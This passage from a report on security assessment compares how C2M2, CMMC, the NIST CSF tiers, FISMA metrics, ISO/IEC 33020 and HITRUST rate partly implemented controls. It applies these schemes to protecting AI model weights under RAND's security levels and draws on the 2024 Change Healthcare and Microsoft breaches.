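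Neither average shows which practices the company performs. A domain at MIL2 has every MIL1 and MIL2 practice in place, but a company with a weighted average of 2 may lack many of them in the group that matters most. If all three functions hold copies of the weights, a thief can target the least protected one, so the lowest level is the most informative of the three figures. The department acknowledges that a combined score can be misleading and suggests giving the range instead, here MIL1 to MIL3.

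### Who sees the results

C2M2 is voluntary. The Department of Energy states that the model is not part of any regulatory framework and "is not intended for regulatory use". It also calls the practices descriptive rather than prescriptive, and keeps them abstract so that different kinds of organizations can interpret them. This helps a company decide what to improve, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company's answer is wrong.

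The results stay with the organization. The self-evaluation tools store their data on the user's machine. The Department of Energy will run a free workshop for US energy organizations that ask for one, but says that it never collects or shares data from these sessions. In an earlier list of frequently asked questions, the Department of Energy (2014) promised not to keep any evaluation data and, if the workshop had used one of its laptops, to delete the data at the end of the day.

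Participants have less reason to exaggerate when their results are private, because nobody outside the organization will reward them for a high level. But nobody outside checks their answers either. The department had received more than 3,500 requests for one version of the tool by late 2025, but it has no record from the workshops it runs that would show whether organizations with higher levels suffer fewer breaches.

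### When a C2M2 user faces a CMMC assessment

Some energy companies are also defense contractors, so they may use C2M2 by choice and need CMMC for their contracts. The Department of Energy sponsored a guide for them. An early draft is *C2M2-CMMC Supplemental Guidance* (2022), from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. The department dates the final version to January 2024, and Friedman (2024) reports in *Energy Dept. releases guide to help maturity model stakeholders understand Pentagon’s CMMC* that it came out on February 5.

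The draft C2M2-CMMC Supplemental Guidance states that C2M2 has no "reciprocity" with CMMC, so a contractor can't submit C2M2 results in place of a CMMC self-assessment or certification. The final version confirms that the two schemes' levels do not correspond, according to Industrial Cyber's *C2M2-CMMC Supplemental Guidance published for users pursuing CMMC certification*. A company at MIL2 in every domain therefore can't conclude that it would pass CMMC Level 2.

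One reason is that CMMC requires more evidence. In a C2M2 workshop, participants' answers are recorded, and the organization does not have to support them with documents. For CMMC, it needs evidence for each assessment objective, even in a self-assessment. A company that answered Fully for its asset inventory after a short discussion would have to produce the inventory for CMMC. It would also have to show every asset within the scope of the assessment in its system security plan and on a network diagram, as Software Engineering Institute staff explain in the draft.

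The scope may also change. For C2M2, the company chooses which function to evaluate, often to match a department or a service, whereas the scope for CMMC depends on where the sensitive information is. If an engineer in another department keeps some of that information on a laptop, the CMMC assessment could include the laptop even if the C2M2 evaluation does not.

There is also no rule for converting the answers into findings. Suppose the company answered Largely because one action remained. If a CMMC objective requires that action, the finding is NOT MET. If no objective mentions it, the finding could be MET. The answer doesn't show which case applies, but the workshop notes might, because the scribe should have recorded the remaining action, so the notes may be more useful than the grade to a company preparing for CMMC.

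A company going the other way, from CMMC to C2M2, could have a MET finding for every CMMC requirement and still miss MIL2 because it lacks documented procedures or adequate staff. The draft explains that NIST left many policies and procedures out of SP 800-171 because it expected companies to have them already. CMMC assessors may still ask to see such documents as evidence.

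## What the NIST Cybersecurity Framework tiers describe

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) also has a four-step scale. Its tiers describe how an organization governs and manages cybersecurity risk as a whole, unlike C2M2's four answers, which each describe one practice. Assessors often use the tiers to grade controls, although NIST did not write them for that purpose.

### Outcomes, profiles and tiers

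*The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) is the current version and is meant for organizations of any size in any industry. Its Core is a list of desirable outcomes. Six broad Functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) divide into 22 Categories, and each Category into Subcategories, which are specific outcomes such as "Incidents are contained". Each organization decides how to achieve them.

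A Profile describes an organization in terms of these outcomes. The Current Profile covers the outcomes it achieves or attempts now, and the Target Profile covers those it has chosen to aim for. An organization can apply a Tier to its Profiles to describe how rigorously it governs and manages risk. The table condenses NIST's descriptions.

| Tier | Risk governance | Risk management |
|---|---|---|
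| 1, Partial | The organization applies its risk strategy and sets priorities ad hoc | It has limited awareness of its risks and deals with them irregularly, case by case |
| 2, Risk Informed | Management approves practices, but they may not be organization-wide policy; risk objectives, threats or business needs inform priorities | It is aware of its risks but has no organization-wide approach, and shares information informally |
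| 3, Repeatable | Practices are formal policy; the organization carries them out as intended, reviews them and regularly updates them | It has an organization-wide approach, skilled staff and consistent methods for responding to changes in risk |
| 4, Adaptive | Executives monitor cybersecurity risk alongside financial risk, and the budget reflects current and predicted risks | It adapts its practices using past experience and predictive indicators, and responds quickly to evolving threats |

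Nearly every tier description is about the organization, its management or its executives. None of the descriptions mentions a particular control, such as multifactor authentication, or the number of accounts it should cover. Tier 3 comes closest to setting a standard for controls, because an organization must carry out its policies as intended, but those policies could still require too little.

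The word "Partial" is likely to cause confusion because it describes an unfinished practice in C2M2 ("Partially Implemented") but informal risk management in the CSF. An organization at the CSF's Partial tier could still have finished every control it set out to install.

In SP 1302, a two-page quick-start guide to the tiers, NIST (2024) says that an organization's leaders generally decide which tier it should be at, considering its threats, legal duties, goals and resources. They can choose one tier for the whole organization or different tiers for different Functions or Categories. NIST advises that either approach gives a better sense of current risk management than choosing tiers for individual Subcategories, though it doesn't forbid doing so.

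In the guide's example, leaders decide that the organization should be at Tier 2 for Identify and Protect. The Current Profile then shows how well each Category in those Functions matches the Tier 2 description, and the Target Profile shows the improvements needed to match it fully. The tier is therefore partly a goal, and an organization that "selects" Tier 2 may not have reached it.

NIST calls its tier descriptions "notional" and lets organizations rewrite them or use their own. This is convenient inside a company, where everyone can consult the same definitions, but it makes a tier much less informative to outsiders, because two companies that both report Tier 3 may have used different descriptions.

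### Are the tiers maturity levels?

For a decade, NIST said that the framework's tiers were not maturity levels. *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.0* (2014) states that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels" and adds that success depends on achieving the outcomes in the Target Profile, whatever the tier. NIST repeated this position in a 2015 web page, *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, which explains that the tiers help an organization judge whether it has integrated cybersecurity well enough into its other risk management, given its mission and appetite for risk.

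NIST kept the sentence in version 1.1 of its *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), but softened the surrounding text slightly by acknowledging that the choice of tier "naturally" affects Profiles and should influence how an organization judges its progress. It also changed some tier descriptions. In version 1.0, a Tier 2 organization had defined and implemented its procedures and given staff adequate resources. Version 1.1 dropped both conditions from Tier 2, so an organization with too few security staff could fit that part of the description better in 2018 than in 2014 without having changed anything.

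While NIST was drafting version 2.0, Ali (2023) suggested in a public comment that it relabel the tiers "maturity levels or maturity tiers", citing CMMC as an example of existing usage. NIST kept the word "Tiers", but the 2.0 text that defines them no longer includes the sentence saying that they are not maturity levels. The definition still concerns "the rigor of an organization's cybersecurity risk governance and management practices", and NIST's online glossary entry, *CSF Tier*, repeats it.

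The omission probably doesn't mean that NIST changed its mind, since it still doesn't call the tiers maturity levels. The old denial also distinguished the two less clearly than it seemed to, because all three versions of the framework describe a progression and encourage organizations to move up it when the benefits justify the cost. The Department of Energy gives similar advice on C2M2.

A more useful difference is that C2M2 has a rule for earning a level and the CSF has none for reaching a tier. Secure Controls Framework's *Why Are NIST CSF Tiers Not A Traditional Maturity Model?* calls the lack of defined criteria a "glaring weakness" for anyone who wants to measure maturity with the tiers. The organization has an interest in saying so because it promotes its own maturity model, but the criticism seems right. An assessor can tell whether a company performs all of C2M2's MIL2 practices,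 but has no comparable list for deciding whether a company with a formal policy and patchy reviews is at Tier 2 or Tier 3.

### How the tiers became scores

A Current Profile should show "how or to what extent" the organization achieves each outcome, but NIST prescribes no scale for the extent. The tiers are the only numbered scale in the framework, and until version 2.0 NIST called them "Implementation Tiers", so it is not surprising that people used them to grade implementation.

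A template from the vendor ISMS Copilot has users assign an "Implementation Tier" from 0 to 4 to each relevant category and subcategory, then summarize overall maturity. Tiers 1 to 4 use NIST's names, and the template adds 0 for "Not Implemented". The first two steps therefore describe different things. A 0 means that an outcome is absent, while a 1, under NIST's definition, means that an organization manages risk informally.

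Other assessors use a different scale. According to Packt's *Tiers*, part of a book on the framework, auditing firms tend to rank organizations using Capability Maturity Model Integration, a general model of how well an organization runs its processes. Secure Controls Framework has six levels, starting at 0 for "Not Performed", and roughly equates Tiers 1 to 4 with its levels 1 to 4. These scales suit an individual activity better than the tiers do, but a reader who sees "3" beside an outcome has to find out which scale the assessor used. The choice of scale can matter outside the company, as in the legal case over the software company SolarWinds, which involved internal framework scores.

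The tier descriptions make little sense when applied to many individual outcomes. For example, one Subcategory under Recover is that the organization verifies the integrity of backups before restoring from them. A score of 2, Risk Informed, literally means that management has approved the checks but may not have made them organization-wide policy. It doesn't show whether staff check every backup or one in ten. A score of 4 makes even less sense, since much of the Tier 4 description concerns budgets, executives and culture.

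### Two ways to approve access to model weights

Suppose two AI developers each have to decide which employees may read their model weights.

The first has a written policy under which an employee requests access and their manager approves or rejects the request within a day. Every quarter, the security team confirms that each account with access has an approval on file. The managers follow the policy, but they approve nearly everything because refusing would slow down their own teams. Access also never expires, so 400 people can now copy the weights.

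The second developer has no policy, and its head of infrastructure decides each request herself. She asks what the employee is trying to do, usually offers a way to run the model without reading the weights, and removes access when the work is finished. Five people can copy the weights.

An assessor who used the tiers to score this one activity would probably give the first developer a 3 (Repeatable) and the second a 1 (Partial). But the first developer's control is weak, even though it is applied very reliably, because a thief who needs one careless or corrupt employee has 400 candidates there and only 5 at the second developer. The second developer could even raise its score to 3 by writing down what its head of infrastructure already does and having someone review it, without immediately making the weights safer.

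The score still helps predict future security, because the second developer's control depends on one person, while the first developer can tighten its rule once and expect every manager to follow it. An organization that fully matched Tier 3 would also update its practices as threats changed, so it should eventually notice that 400 people is too many. But the first developer's quarterly review is designed only to confirm that the approvals exist.

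### A government scale for individual items

The US government does have a scale with separate criteria for each item. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires an independent evaluation of each federal agency's security program every year. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, does the evaluation or hires an outside auditor. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets out 25 questions, called metrics. Twenty are core metrics, which inspectors assess every year, and five are supplemental. The metrics follow the six CSF Functions, but their levels differ from the CSF tiers.

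| Level | General description |
|---|---|
| 1, Ad Hoc | The agency has not formalized its policies and procedures, and acts reactively |
| 2, Defined | It has documented them but does not carry them out consistently |
| 3, Consistently Implemented | It carries them out consistently but lacks measures of whether they work |
| 4, Managed and Measurable | It collects such measures across the organization and uses them to make changes |
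| 5, Optimized | It has fully institutionalized them and regularly updates them as threats, technology and needs change |

Each metric has its own version of these descriptions. For example, one measures how far an agency develops and maintains CSF Profiles. At Level 2, the agency has defined procedures for making them. At Level 3, it has current and target Profiles and carries out a prioritized plan to close the gaps between them. At Level 4, it also tracks its progress through measurable objectives. Two inspectors using the same text could still disagree about how it applies.

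The items are broader than most controls, and a developer still reaches a higher level mainly by institutionalizing its practices. Under the general descriptions, the developer with 400 approved employees would be at Level 3 and the one with the careful head of infrastructure at Level 1. The higher levels partly correct for this. To reach Level 4, the first developer would have to measure whether its approvals work, perhaps by counting how many of the 400 had used their access in the past quarter. If only 20 had, it would be obvious that too many employees had access.

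The general descriptions are less helpful for judging unfinished work. An agency with a policy on multifactor authentication could be at Level 2 whether it had protected none of its accounts or half of them. But CISA encourages inspectors to consider the practical effect of weak controls, and to use penetration tests and recent incidents as further evidence.

### From levels to a verdict

The final judgment of a program is either effective or not effective. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) considers a program effective at Level 4 or above, so an agency that carries out all its policies consistently but doesn't measure the results is below the usual threshold. Inspectors can still call a domain, a Function or a whole program effective at a lower level if they judge that this suits the agency's mission, resources and risks.

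Until fiscal 2023, inspectors combined the ratings by taking the most frequent level. They now average the core and supplemental metrics separately, without automatic rounding. In one of CISA's examples, five core metrics under Identify are rated 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4, so the most frequent level is 4 and the average is 3.6. A rule like C2M2's would give 3, the lowest of the five.

An average weights every metric equally, although an agency can hardly monitor equipment it hasn't listed. For fiscal 2025, OMB and the inspectors general's council therefore tested a weighted formula in the background. It gives a group of eight foundational metrics, mostly on governance and inventories, twice the combined weight of the other core metrics. An agency at Level 2 on all eight and Level 4 on the others would score about 2.7, compared with 3.6 under an ordinary average.

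FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports government-wide results from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Inspectors rated 18 of 23 major agencies not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Both counts predate the switch to averages. Agencies and inspectors complained that some of the metrics were not useful.

Agencies' results for fiscal 2025 vary widely. Inspectors general rated the Office of Personnel Management at Level 2 overall (OPM OIG, 2025) and the Department of Housing and Urban Development at Level 3 (HUD OIG). The Environmental Protection Agency reached Level 4 on 19 of the 25 metrics, according to EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). The news outlet FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration was at Level 5 for incident response but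 Level 2 in six other domains, including identity and access management.

The movable cut-off also affects the verdicts. At the National Archives, auditors put three Functions at Level 2 and three at Level 3, and NARA OIG (2025) states that the agency needs Level 4 overall to count as effective. Inspectors used the same metrics for a small environmental agency in fiscal 2026. Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) gives that agency averages of 3.5 for Respond and Recover and 3.67 for Identify, and rates all three effective. This may be reasonable for an agency whose office network is a group of laptops with no servers. But "effective" then means different things at the two agencies, and a reader needs the levels and the inspector's reasons to see how.

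## What partial implementation can mean

An assessor who marks a control "partial" could have any of at least five problems in mind:

- **Coverage:** the control applies to only some of the systems, accounts or routes that need it.
- **Strength:** the control applies where it should, but a capable attacker can defeat it.
- **Consistency over time:** the control works on some days and not on others.
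- **Institutionalization:** the control works now but lacks the documents, money, staff or reviews that would keep it working. C2M2's management progression grades this.
- **Proof:** the control may work perfectly, but nobody has good evidence that it does.

Coverage and consistency overlap a little, since consistency is arguably coverage measured across days instead of systems. It still helps to distinguish them, because an attacker exploits gaps in coverage by searching for an unprotected system and gaps in consistency by waiting for a day when the control lapses.

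### One word, several risks

Four controls for model weights show how much the differences matter. Encryption makes the weight files unreadable without a secret key. Multiparty approval requires two or more people to agree before anyone can do something sensitive, such as copying the weights. Limits on outbound data cap how much can leave the servers in a given time. Monitoring records activity on the systems and alerts staff to anything suspicious. An assessor could reasonably write "partial" for any cell in this table.

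| | Encryption | Multiparty approval | Outbound limits | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Protects the main copy but not the copies saved during training | Applies to the main store but not to backups | One network link has no limit | Some servers send no logs |
| Strength | The key sits on the same server as the files | The second approver reports to the first | The limit would let all the weights out in two days | Alerts catch only well-known attack tools |
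| Consistency | Staff turn it off to speed up large transfers | Staff waive it during outages | Engineers raise the limit for a project and forget to lower it | Nobody reads the alerts at weekends |
| Institutionalization | Only one engineer knows how to replace the keys | Nobody is responsible for replacing approvers who leave | Nobody reviews the limit when the network changes | The team has no budget after this year |
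| Proof | Nobody has tried to read a stolen file without the key | Nobody has tried to copy the weights with one approval | Nobody has tried to exceed the limit | Nobody has staged a theft to see whether an alert appears |

Encryption can be partial because it leaves out the copies saved during training, which exposes those copies, or because the key is stored beside the files, which exposes everything on that server. Encrypting more copies would not fix the second problem, which requires moving the key.

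A multiparty approval rule that staff apply inconsistently may protect the weights less than it appears to. If staff waive the rule during outages, an insider who wants to copy the weights without anyone else's approval can wait for an outage or cause one. A company might follow the rule on 360 days of the year and still get very little protection against that insider.

Unlike the other four, missing proof doesn't itself help a thief. The risk is that the company makes bad decisions because it trusts a control that doesn't work. This is a particular problem with monitoring because a month without alerts could mean that nobody attacked or that the alerts are broken. A NIST finding of "other than satisfied" does not distinguish missing proof from a known weakness.

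### Percentage bands in ISO/IEC 33020

Some assessment schemes rate several of these dimensions separately. ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard for judging how well an organization can carry out a process such as software testing, divides this ability into nine attributes (ISO/IEC, 2019). They include whether the process achieves its purpose, whether the organization plans it and gives it enough resources, whether there is a standard version of the process, and whether the organization checks that people follow it. Each attribute gets its own rating, so a reader can see when a process gets good results but is badly managed.

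The ratings have percentages attached:

| Rating | Achievement of the attribute | Optional finer bands |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0% to 15% | None |
| Partially achieved | Above 15%, up to 50% | Divided at 32.5% |
| Largely achieved | Above 50%, up to 85% | Divided at 67.5% |
| Fully achieved | Above 85%, up to 100% | None |

The scale is still used to assess how the car industry develops its products. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), the forthcoming edition of the assessment model, reproduces the scale unchanged.

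ISO/IEC 33020 rates processes, so its bands must be adapted somewhat to apply to a security control. Suppose the company with 200 accounts reads "achievement" as the share of accounts that have multifactor authentication. At 171 accounts it reaches 85.5%, which is Fully achieved, although the other 29 accounts are still open to anyone with a stolen password. The standard also describes each rating in words, and Fully achieved requires that "no significant weaknesses" exist. Most assessors would probably call 29 open accounts a significant weakness, and would then have to choose between the percentage and the written description.

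The bands also define "largely" differently from C2M2. A company that has protected 120 accounts, or 60%, falls in the Largely achieved band. In C2M2, "largely" applies only to complete practices, so the same company would normally fall below the cut-off. Someone who converted its rating to C2M2 by matching the words would wrongly record a pass.

Information about coverage can also be lost when an assessor combines ratings. A company may run the same process in several places, and the standard calls each of these a process instance. VDA QMC explains that an assessor can rate each instance and then aggregate the results, or rate all the instances together. If each instance is a computing cluster that holds the weights, the separate ratings are worth keeping. ISO/IEC also cautions that a capability level shows that an organization can perform a process at that level, but doesn't guarantee that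 it will.

### How HITRUST scores a control

HITRUST, a US organization that certifies other organizations' security, has a scheme designed for security requirements. Its fullest assessment, called r2, scores each requirement on up to five "maturity levels". HITRUST defines them roughly as follows:

- Policy: a current policy requires the control.
- Procedure: a document explains how to carry it out.
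- Implemented: the control is in place on the systems within the scope of the assessment.
- Measured: the organization monitors whether the control keeps working.
- Managed: the organization corrects the problems that its measurements reveal.

HITRUST scores a control separately on each of five maturity levels: Policy, Procedure, Implemented, Measured and Managed. A control can therefore score high on Implemented and low on Policy. Measured and Managed are optional in an r2 assessment, and HITRUST's two lighter assessments, i1 and e1, score only Implemented.

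For each of the five, the assessor judges "strength" and "coverage" and looks up the combination in a grid. In the rubric from HITRUST (2023), the "strength" of an implementation is the share of systems or facilities that have the control, which is called coverage elsewhere in this comparison. HITRUST's "coverage" is the share of the requirement's elements that the organization has implemented, and those elements are much like NIST's assessment objectives. Neither term refers to how well the control resists attack.

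The table shows each rating, the points it earns, and how it would apply to encryption at a developer that keeps its weights on 20 servers. In this example, the servers with encryption meet every element of the requirement.

| Rating | Range | Share of points awarded | Servers with encryption, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Compliant | 0–10% | 0% | 0–2 |
| Somewhat Compliant | 11–32% | 25% | 3–6 |
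| Partially Compliant | 33–65% | 50% | 7–13 |
| Mostly Compliant | 66–89% | 75% | 14–17 |
| Fully Compliant | 90–100% | 100% | 18–20 |

A developer with two unencrypted servers therefore gets full points for implementation. Rounding up is sensible for a hospital with thousands of machines, where someone is always replacing a few. It is harder to defend for 20 servers that each hold a complete copy of the weights.

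HITRUST also averages scores when parts of an organization differ. In its example, the procedure at one data center scores 75% and the procedure at the other scores 0%. The average is 37.5%, which makes the organization Partially Compliant.

The scheme handles institutionalization better. An unwritten policy can earn no more than Somewhat Compliant, even if everyone understands and follows it. The developer whose head of infrastructure personally decides who may read the weights would score poorly on Policy and Procedure but could score fully on Implemented. Documents still count for a good deal of the total, since Policy carries 15% of a control's score and Procedure 20%, according to the assessment firm Wolf & Company.

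HITRUST addresses consistency partly by requiring a new or repaired control to operate for at least 90 days before the assessor tests it, so a company can't put its controls in place the week before the assessor arrives. For a control that people carry out as needed, such as approving requests to copy the weights, the assessor must then sample at least 25 cases if there are 250 or more. If staff bypassed the approval rule in three of a year's 300 requests, a random sample of 25 would miss all three about 77% of the time.

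The Measured score, which concerns proof, is the most demanding of the five. A measurement counts only if the organization has documented seven things about it, including what it measures, how often, and who gathers the data. If even one is missing, HITRUST instructs assessors to treat it as if there were no measurement, so the graded score contains a pass-fail judgment. Scores rise if people outside the control owner's influence do the measuring, and rise further if the organization tracks the results over time against a target.

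HITRUST scores Managed by the share of identified problems that the organization has dealt with. An organization that found no problems in the past year counts as having dealt with nearly all of them. The rubric gives no credit for Managed if the Measured score is Non-Compliant, so organizations are not rewarded for failing to look for problems.

HITRUST's five scores therefore cover institutionalization, coverage and proof fairly well, and consistency to some extent. Whether they cover strength depends on how the requirement is worded. An assessor will notice that encryption keys are on the wrong server if the requirement specifies where to keep them, but if it only calls for encryption, the developer can score 100% with the keys stored beside the files.

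Some scales combine several dimensions into one, which loses more information. CIS's *2021 NCSR Maturity Levels Response Scale* (2021) has seven steps. Step 4 is for organizations that have a formal policy and have begun to write standards or procedures, step 5 is for those still implementing what they have documented, and step 6 is for those that have tested and verified the implementation. An organization with an excellent, thoroughly tested control but no documents does not fit any of these steps, because the scale places documentation before implementation.

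### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the easiest of the five dimensions to express as a percentage, but the percentage is easy to misread. Suppose a control protects a share *c* of the routes to the weights, and an attacker makes *k* independent tries, each on a route picked at random. The chance that every try meets a protected route is c^k, so the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − c^k.

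| Coverage | One try | Ten tries | Fifty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

At 95% coverage, a single try has a 5% chance of finding a gap, and fifty tries have a 92% chance of finding at least one. At 90% coverage, where HITRUST's top rating begins, ten tries are more likely than not to find at least one.

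The formula assumes that all the routes are equivalent, so that a gap in one is as useful as a gap in another. It also assumes that the attacker chooses blindly and remembers nothing between tries, that the control stops every attempt where it applies, and that nobody notices the failed attempts and responds.

A real attacker can usually do better than blind tries. The simplest improvement, not trying the same route twice, helps only slightly. If 10 of 200 accounts are open, fifty tries on different accounts have a 95% chance of reaching one of them, compared with 92% for blind tries, and if the first 190 tries all fail, the 191st is certain to succeed. Knowing where to look helps much more, because gaps tend to be in old, forgotten or unusual systems. If a login page reveals whether it asks for a second proof of identity, an attacker can check every page before using a stolen password, and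 then needs only one attempt, whether coverage is 50% or 99%.

Repeated failed attempts can set off alerts or lock an account, so an attacker may not get fifty tries. Even an open account may not give access to the weights if other controls protect them.

How much credit 95% coverage deserves therefore depends on the attacker. RAND's lowest category includes hackers who make untargeted attacks, and they behave somewhat like the blind attacker in the formula. Against them, going from 50% to 95% is a large improvement. A well-resourced group targeting one company can search for gaps in coverage, so the same improvement may only delay it.

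### Controls that improve with each step

For other controls, half the work brings roughly half the benefit. The clearest example is reducing the number of people who can copy the weights. As an illustration, if each person with access had a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 33% with 400 people, 18% with 200, and 0.5% with five. A developer that planned to cut access from 400 people to five but has only reached 200 is still much safer than before.

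The mathematics is almost the same as for coverage, since each extra person is one more chance for something to go wrong. But an attacker can find an unprotected account more easily than an employee who will take a bribe. A program can test 400 accounts in an afternoon, whereas an outsider who wants to bribe one of 400 employees has to approach them one at a time, and any of them might report it. So removing 200 people reduces the attacker's opportunities, while protecting half of the accounts mostly sends the attacker to the other half.

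Lowering a limit on outbound data gives the monitoring team more time to notice a theft. If the weights take up two terabytes, stealing them takes two days at a limit of one terabyte a day, 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day, and 200 days at 10 gigabytes a day. This holds only if every link has a limit, so the control needs complete coverage before gradual improvements in strength are worth much.

For controls like these, the underlying figure is more useful than a grade. A reader learns more from "two hundred people can copy the weights" than from "partially implemented", and nobody has to agree on where "largely implemented" begins.

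### Two breaches through a gap

In two large breaches that companies disclosed in early 2024, attackers got in through an account or server that lacked multifactor authentication, even though the organization's rules required it.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes medical claims and payments across the United States. Witty (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive, told a House subcommittee in *Examining the Change Healthcare Cyberattack* that criminals used stolen credentials on February 12 to enter a portal that gives employees remote access to their desktops. The portal had no multifactor authentication. The intruders moved through the network, took data, and encrypted the company's systems with ransomware nine days after getting in. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*, Witty estimated that the stolen data concerned "maybe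 a third" of Americans.

UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty* adds that company policy did require multifactor authentication on external-facing applications. The server was an old one acquired with Change Healthcare in late 2022, and staff were still bringing it up to UnitedHealth's standards. The company had more than 1,300 people in its security program and spent about $300 million a year on it, so it would have looked strong by most measures of institutionalization.

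It is still unclear whether anyone had checked that server. UnitedHealth told the Senate Finance Committee that some of Change Healthcare's systems had HITRUST certification and that outside parties had assessed the company regularly. But it did not answer when asked whether those audits had found the missing authentication. Wyden (2024), then the committee's chairman, wrote to Witty in October to ask again whether auditors had ever reviewed the server. The server may have been outside the scope of any certification, so it would be unfair to conclude that HITRUST's scoring missed the gap.

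The company's later assurances also vary. CyberScoop reported that Witty told senators that all of UnitedHealth's external systems now had multifactor authentication. In its written answers, UnitedHealth promised only to keep working to ensure that it was "broadly deployed". An assessor could check whether the first statement was true, but almost any level of coverage could satisfy the second.

The other breach was at Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in January that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading some of Microsoft's corporate email. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on January 12, 2024. The attackers took emails and attachments from a very small percentage of corporate accounts, but these included accounts of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and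 legal staff.

The attackers got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. According to a more detailed description from Microsoft, they targeted a limited number of accounts and made few attempts on each, using internet connections that looked like those of ordinary households. This helped them avoid detection and account lockouts until a password worked. The compromised account belonged to an old test environment and had no multifactor authentication. From there the attackers took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give themselves access to mailboxes. Microsoft says that if the same team set up that environment today, mandatory policy and workflows would ensure that it had multifactor authentication.

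Both gaps were in old systems that newer rules had not yet reached, rather than in random places, so the odds of a breach were probably worse than a coverage percentage would suggest. Each gap also only let the attackers in. The intruders at Change Healthcare then had to gain higher privileges to reach the server that manages accounts across the network, and the group at Microsoft needed a test application with far more access than a test should have. Better controls further inside might have contained either attack.

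Two breaches can't show how often gaps like these lead to theft, because organizations with similar gaps and no breach rarely make the news. They do suggest that when coverage is incomplete, an assessor should list the systems that still lack the control and the reason for each. Such a list would have identified the portal and the test account, whereas a figure such as 98% would not. After the attack, Microsoft said that it would apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes".

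## Applying both judgments to RAND's Security Level 3

RAND's benchmarks already account for some partly implemented controls. When a control can be more or less strict, RAND often splits it into steps and assigns each step to a security level, much as C2M2 does with the asset inventory. A developer that has taken only the early steps can then fully meet a lower level's requirement, so its control doesn't have to be called "partial".

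### How RAND turns degrees into requirements

The table shows five controls that RAND treats this way. Under Zero Trust, a system checks every access request, even one from inside the company's own network. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sorts progress toward Zero Trust into four stages. An independent security layer is one that the security team believes would hold even if every other layer failed.

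| Control | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust stage | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal | No new step |
| Software updates | "Moderately frequent": two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | "Frequent": for example, 7 days for personal devices and 21 for production systems | "Very frequent": for critical updates, for example, 2 days and 7 days | No new step | No new step |
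| Weight encryption | "Best effort", at least 128-bit | At least 256-bit, with all keys in a key management system | Weights and keys on machines that run nothing less secure | Encryption during use as well, "when available" | No way to recover a lost key |
| Independent security layers | None required | None required | Two | Four | Eight |
| Security team | Possibly one person | A qualified team on call at all hours | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people | No new step |

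Suppose a developer takes 14 days to install critical updates on its production systems. It meets the SL2 deadline in the table but not the SL3 one. A pass-fail assessor can record both findings, and even without a grade, a reader can learn from them roughly how fast the developer updates its software. Because the levels are cumulative, a developer that missed the SL2 deadline could not reach SL3 either.

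These steps mostly measure how strict or strong a control is. RAND usually requires full coverage from the start. For example, the SL2 rules on storing weights apply to every copy.

A few requirements do tighten in steps from one level to the next. At SL1, a company may keep its weights "primarily (but not necessarily exclusively)" with a cloud provider, while SL3 allows only a small number of centrally managed locations. Caps on outgoing data apply to some interfaces at SL3 and to all of them at SL4. But a developer that updates 95% of its machines on time falls between two steps, and RAND gives no rule for recording that.

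Zero Trust works differently because its steps come from CISA's maturity model rather than from RAND. An assessor has to grade the company on CISA's scale and then check whether the grade reaches Advanced, the stage that RAND requires at SL3. A finding of "met" therefore depends on a graded judgment.

### Requirements that resist a yes or no

The words "when available" in the table apply to confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND wants this protection to withstand physical attacks, but the AI chips of 2024 did not offer that. If a developer lacked it, an assessor could mark the requirement "not met" or, because nobody sold a suitable chip, "not applicable".

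The answer was still unclear two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial vendors still exclude physical attacks from the threats they plan for.

"When available" applies only at SL4, but SL3 has similar wording. At SL3, a developer should enforce its security policies through code "whenever feasible", buy hardware from suppliers that reviewers have found "relatively secure", and hire an "extremely capable" outside team to attack its systems. To judge the first requirement, an assessor has to decide which policies the developer could have enforced through code, as well as which ones it did.

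Even the numbers in SL3 are often only examples. One way to meet SL3 is to let approved researchers run their own code on a server that holds the weights, provided the company caps total output. RAND suggests a cap of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a limit of, say, 50 accounts.

For a one-terabyte model, a single researcher who used the whole quota would take out data equal to 1.2% of the model's size in a year, and 50 researchers would take out 60%. A developer could therefore follow one of RAND's examples exactly and fail the other. Examples like these help a security team design a system, but they don't give an outside assessor a threshold.

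SL3 also calls for implementing NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent", a standard that assessors do judge pass-fail. That one measure covers the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2. Another line refers to CMMC Level 3, which the Department of Defense was still defining when RAND wrote its report. Together, the two lines now cover 134 requirements.

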